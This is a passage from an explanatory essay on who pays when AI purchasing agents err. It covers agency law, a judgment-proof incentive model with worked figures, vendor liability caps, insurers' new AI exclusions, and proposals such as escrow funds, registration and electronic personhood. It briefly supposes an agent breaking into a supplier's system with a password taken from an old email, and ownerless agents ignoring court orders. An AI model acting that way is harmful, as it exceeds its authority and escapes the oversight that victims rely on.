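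Software cannot give this warranty because section 3.05 of the American Law Institute's text makes an agent's own duties and liabilities depend on its legal capacity, and software has none. Tolland often will not need the warranty, because a court can treat the order as Hale's own. If Brightdesk is Hale's legal agent and places orders in Hale's name, Brightdesk may be giving the warranty itself, and Tolland could claim the $20,000 from it. Brightdesk could avoid that liability by printing a disclaimer on every order, though some suppliers might then refuse to deal with it.

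### Whether human agents could pay

In practice, few employees pay for their mistakes. The British government appointed a committee to study the effects of *Lister*. Its report, the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), called such cases "exceedingly infrequent". In one of them, a court in Sunderland ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken him more than nine years. Injured people sued employers because employers had the money. Many insurers had already agreed not to pursue an employee for injuring a colleague unless the employer consented.

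Much the same is true of contracts. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, explains that the agent usually cannot bear the loss from a mistaken deal, because the agent is too poor, has fled or has put assets out of reach. Rasmusen therefore asks whether the principal or the third party could have avoided the mistake more cheaply. Hale could have set a spending limit, and Tolland could have telephoned about the tenfold jump. That comparison changes little when software replaces the clerk.

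Some protection does disappear when the agent owns nothing. The committee opposed freeing employees from claims by the people they injured, partly because an injured person may need to sue the employee if the employer is insolvent. An employee's liability can also allow a claimant to recover money from the employee's insurer, and Hale's software has no insurer of its own. In one case, an employer won more than £9,000 from a driver who took his colleagues to work, and the committee thought the employer's real aim had been to make the driver's insurers pay.

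The loss is larger when software replaces a broker or a lawyer, who often has a firm, savings and professional insurance. A furniture shop that replaces its buying agent with a Brightdesk subscription may give up a claim worth several hundred thousand dollars, while a shop that replaces a junior clerk gives up very little.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company with too little money to pay for the harm its software can do is a more serious problem than software that owns nothing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a simple model to work out how a lack of assets affects the care people take to avoid causing harm.

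Let *x* be the amount a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm an accident causes and *y* the company's assets. For society, the best level of precaution is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A company that must pay for every accident it causes, but can lose only what it has, minimises a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

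Suppose Fernway, a two-person company, uses AI agents to manage stock for 300 shops. Each year there is a 10% chance that the agents will crash suppliers' systems and cause $1,000,000 of harm. An approval step costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 5%. It would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having.

Fernway has $200,000, so an accident can cost it no more than that. The approval step would save it an average of only $10,000 (5% of $200,000), which is less than the step's $30,000 price, so Fernway does not buy it. It would buy the step only if its assets exceeded $600,000, because 5% of $600,000 is $30,000.

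That threshold assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If a court would regard the approval step as proper care, buying it removes the whole 10% risk of paying instead of halving it, so a company buys the step once its assets exceed $300,000.

| Fernway's assets | Average saving from the step under strict liability | Average saving under negligence | Does Fernway spend the $30,000? |
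|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Only under negligence |
| $700,000 | $35,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 or more | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

In the table, the cost of the step is separate from the assets a victim could take. If Fernway paid for the step out of those assets, the threshold under strict liability would fall slightly, to $570,000.

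For companies of middling wealth, then, strict liability can produce less care than negligence. This complicates the case for strict liability for AI agents.

Fernway also has too much reason to use the agents at all. Under strict liability it expects to pay 10% of $200,000, or $20,000 a year, so it will run them if they are worth more than that to it. But running them costs society at least $80,000 a year: $30,000 for the approval step and an average of $50,000 in remaining harm.

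Small companies caused large accidents long before AI. AI agents add to this problem by letting two people with almost no assets manage stock for 300 shops. A business that did the same work by hand could cause as much harm, but it would need a large staff and would probably have built up some capital or borrowed from a bank that insisted on insurance. A rich company can also deliberately try to avoid paying for harm by putting its agents in a subsidiary with an empty bank account. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but a victim cannot count on it.

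### What Hale could recover from its suppliers

Hale can afford to pay Tolland and then has to try to get the money back. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show what a developer such as Corvid might offer a vendor such as Brightdesk:

- **A cap.** Neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and product liability as well as to breach of contract.
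- **Excluded losses.** Neither side pays for indirect or consequential losses, including lost profits, revenue and data.
- **No warranty.** The service comes "as is", and the customer has to decide where its output needs human review.
- **An indemnity.** Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that its paid use of the service infringed intellectual property, and pay any resulting judgment. The cap does not apply to this promise.

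OpenAI's terms have the same 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims, unless the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features. The indemnity doesn't cover features still in testing. A section on agentic features makes users responsible for what the agents do, for supervising them and for "transactions made on your behalf".

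Both developers are therefore willing to take on a large legal risk over copyright. They could make a similar promise to cover an agent's mistaken purchases, but they would have to price it, and they have less control over what a customer's agent can access than over what goes into training.

Suppose Brightdesk copies these terms into its contract with Hale, which pays it $1,000 a month.

| Hale's loss | Amount | Most Hale could recover | Left with Hale |
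|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling 900 unwanted chairs | $24,300 | $12,000 | $12,300 |
| Compensating Tolland for the crashed stock system | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |

Hale would probably not recover even $12,000. Hale would first have to prove that Brightdesk was careless or broke the contract, in which Brightdesk promises very little. Brightdesk would also argue that a loss on reselling chairs is indirect. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate injury, but a misread order is neither. A large retailer might negotiate a higher cap, but a customer paying $1,000 a month, as Hale does, probably could not.

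Brightdesk is in a similar position with Corvid. If one fault in the model cost each of Brightdesk's 200 customers at least $12,000, Brightdesk could owe them $2.4 million, a full year's revenue. If it had paid Corvid $400,000 in fees, it could recover at most that amount from Corvid. A vendor with few other assets would fail, and Hale would be one of many creditors sharing what was left.

The terms can even shift losses to companies with less money. A customer of Anthropic must indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the customer's "Inputs or other data", and the cap does not apply to this promise either. If Corvid had the same clause and Tolland sued it over the break-in, Corvid might argue that the claim related to Hale's instruction and the old email containing the password. If that argument succeeded, Brightdesk would have to cover Corvid's losses from the claim, unless the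 claim arose from Corvid's own violation of the law or breach of contract.

Tolland signed none of these contracts, so the caps do not bind it. If it can prove a tort against Corvid, it can claim the full $60,000, subject to the limits on recovering purely financial losses.

### Making a richer company liable

One of Shavell's remedies extends liability to someone who has assets and can control the party likely to cause harm. If Corvid had to pay for Fernway's accidents, the approval step would save Corvid an average of $50,000 a year. Corvid could then require Fernway to use it, or pay for it and raise its prices.

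This works only to the extent that Corvid can control what Fernway does. A company that has published its model's weights cannot make Fernway do anything. A company that hosts the model can insist on an approval step, but may not know whether Fernway's founders read the requests before approving them. It might also stop serving companies as small as Fernway, including careful ones.

Corvid's indemnity from Brightdesk would weaken the remedy but not defeat it. Corvid could recover what it paid only if Brightdesk had the money, so it would still have a reason to check how well funded its customers were.

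### Compulsory insurance

Shavell's model also explains why Fernway is unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If it insured against the full $1,000,000, four-fifths of the premium would cover harm it could not have paid for anyway.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. Full cover would cost Fernway $100,000 a year without the approval step and $50,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. Fernway would spend $30,000 on the step to save $50,000 in premiums. Its total cost would be $80,000, the same as the cost to society, so it would stop using agents that were worth less than $80,000 a year.

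All this depends on whether the insurer can tell if Fernway has the step. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and Fernway has no reason to buy the step. Companies with $700,000, which would have bought the step without insurance, might drop it too.

AI agents may be easier to insure than people because an insurer could check some of the precautions more easily. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check easily, with behaviour that is harder to check, such as how well a company trains its staff. A spending limit or a blocked login is more like a safety device. An insurer could read the settings and test them remotely, though it would have to test again whenever Corvid updated the model. It would still be hard to check how carefully an employee reads approval requests.

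### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover, and many are becoming less willing. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they might cover it by default. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now adding explicit wording that sometimes covers AI but more often excludes it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI, given in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That almost certainly includes an agent built on a language model.

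The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. They would matter to a company whose AI-controlled robot broke a delivery driver's arm. They matter less to Hale, because even without them a general liability policy would not have covered unwanted chairs, and the standard form defines tangible property to exclude electronic data.

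A separate exclusion from the insurer Berkley threatens Brightdesk more. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exclusion removes cover for any use or development of AI. Berkley wrote it for three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that a company's professional mistakes cause its customers. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* confirms that some insurers have begun using such absolute exclusions.

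Nobody yet knows how common the exclusions will become. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that she expected some version to appear in most types of policy. She also said some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, could not say how many insurers were using them. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses.

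Insurance cover is still available. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may pay for lost business when a logistics platform that uses AI fails, and that technology errors and omissions policies may cover some privacy claims. Hale should read its policies before relying on this cover, because no court has yet given a leading interpretation of the new exclusions.

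If the exclusions spread, compulsory insurance could effectively ban small companies' agents, because a company like Fernway would have to buy cover that nobody would sell it. A legislature could set up a public fund for unpaid victims, as New Jersey and New York did for car accidents. The fund would compensate Fernway's victims, but Fernway would have no reason to buy the approval step unless its contributions to the fund depended on its precautions.

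### A fund attached to the agent

Roman law offers a model for giving the agent money of its own. A master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, though the master still owned it. Someone who made a deal with the slave could sue the master, but normally only for the value of the fund, minus whatever the slave owed the master, plus any benefit the master had received from the deal.

The *peculium* protected the owner by limiting his liability. If American law copied it and Hale's software had a fund of $20,000, Hale might owe Tolland $20,000 instead of $90,000. But a Roman master owed the full amount if he had ordered the particular deal or put the slave in charge of a business. Hale gave its software the job of buying stock, so under the Roman rules Tolland might have a good claim to the whole price.

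Capping tort claims at the amount in the fund would create the judgment-proof problem where it doesn't already exist. Suppose Hale has $5 million and runs agents as risky as Fernway's. Without a cap, the $30,000 approval step saves Hale an average of $50,000, so Hale buys it. With liability capped at $20,000, the step would save Hale only $1,000, so Hale would skip it, just as a company with almost no assets would.

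A fund is more useful as an addition to the owner's liability. Fernway's $200,000 may go to its landlord or its bank before an injured supplier gets to court, whereas a deposit reserved for victims would still be there. But a deposit as large as $1,000,000 would shut Fernway out of the market even if it could easily afford the average cost of its accidents. Shavell discusses this drawback of asset requirements in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. Insurance lets many companies share one pool of money, so each needs to set aside much less.

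### Legal personhood with capital

A legislature could go further and make the agent a legal person with its own capital. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The phrase alarmed many people, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts, although its purpose was to assign liability.

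Lawmakers have given companies legal personality for practical reasons. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) separates such reasons from arguments based on moral worth and autonomy, and finds that neither is currently enough to justify personhood for AI. Only the practical argument matters to Tolland, which wants to be paid regardless of the software's moral worth.

Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that human shareholders would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The AI systems would need the company's resources to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Arbel and co-authors argue that, over time, this would produce stable entities that respond to the threat of damages as a well-run company does.

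That prediction requires AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and protect the money they need for them. Hale's software fills in purchase orders and has shown no sign of doing either. For agents like Hale's, the A-corp's incentives would have to come from its shareholders, who could lose their investment. An A-corp with $200,000 would then refuse to buy the approval step, as Fernway did. It would need more capital or compulsory insurance, and a legislature can also require either from an ordinary company.

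In a paper whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is "neither necessary nor sufficient". She divides AI agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. Hale's agent has a known developer, vendor and deployer, so Tolland has companies to sue and would gain nothing from making the agent a legal person.

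Rajagopalan tests five doctrines, including agency law, negligence and strict liability, on agents that nobody admits to running, and finds that they all fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Legal personhood alone would not help. The victim could name the agent as the defendant, but there would still be nobody to appear in court, no money to collect and no way to stop the agent.

Her alternative draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and trucks. It combines registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, records covering the agent's whole lifetime, and a power to suspend it. These rules would be fairly easy to enforce against Fernway, since a payment company could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. They would be less effective against someone determined to hide, who would not register and might use services that did not check registration.

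### An agent with a wallet

AI agents can already have access to money. The section of OpenAI's terms on agents' purchases mentions a ChatGPT Wallet and tells users to monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the payment provider. But if Hale puts $20,000 in a wallet for its software to spend, the money still belongs to Hale, just as the petty cash in a clerk's drawer does. If Tolland won a case against Hale, it could collect from the wallet and from Hale's other accounts.

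The wallet limits one kind of damage, because the software cannot spend more than the wallet contains. But the software can still order on credit. With only $20,000 in the wallet, Hale's agent could promise to pay Tolland $90,000 in thirty days.

Compensation is harder to collect when an AI agent holds cryptocurrency. A program can hold the secret key that authorizes payments from a wallet, and the person who launched the program may have disappeared. A victim might see the money on a public ledger but have no way to collect it, since the threat of punishment does not deter a program from ignoring a court order. Some companies that issue digital currencies can freeze a wallet, and a court could order them to do so.

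Money in a wallet would protect Tolland better if Hale's software could not spend it. Hale could leave $20,000 with an escrow company, which would pay Tolland if an arbitrator found that the software had placed an order without authority. Tolland could then be paid even if Hale became insolvent, provided the agreement kept the money out of reach of Hale's other creditors. A bank guarantee could protect a supplier in the same way when the buyer is human.
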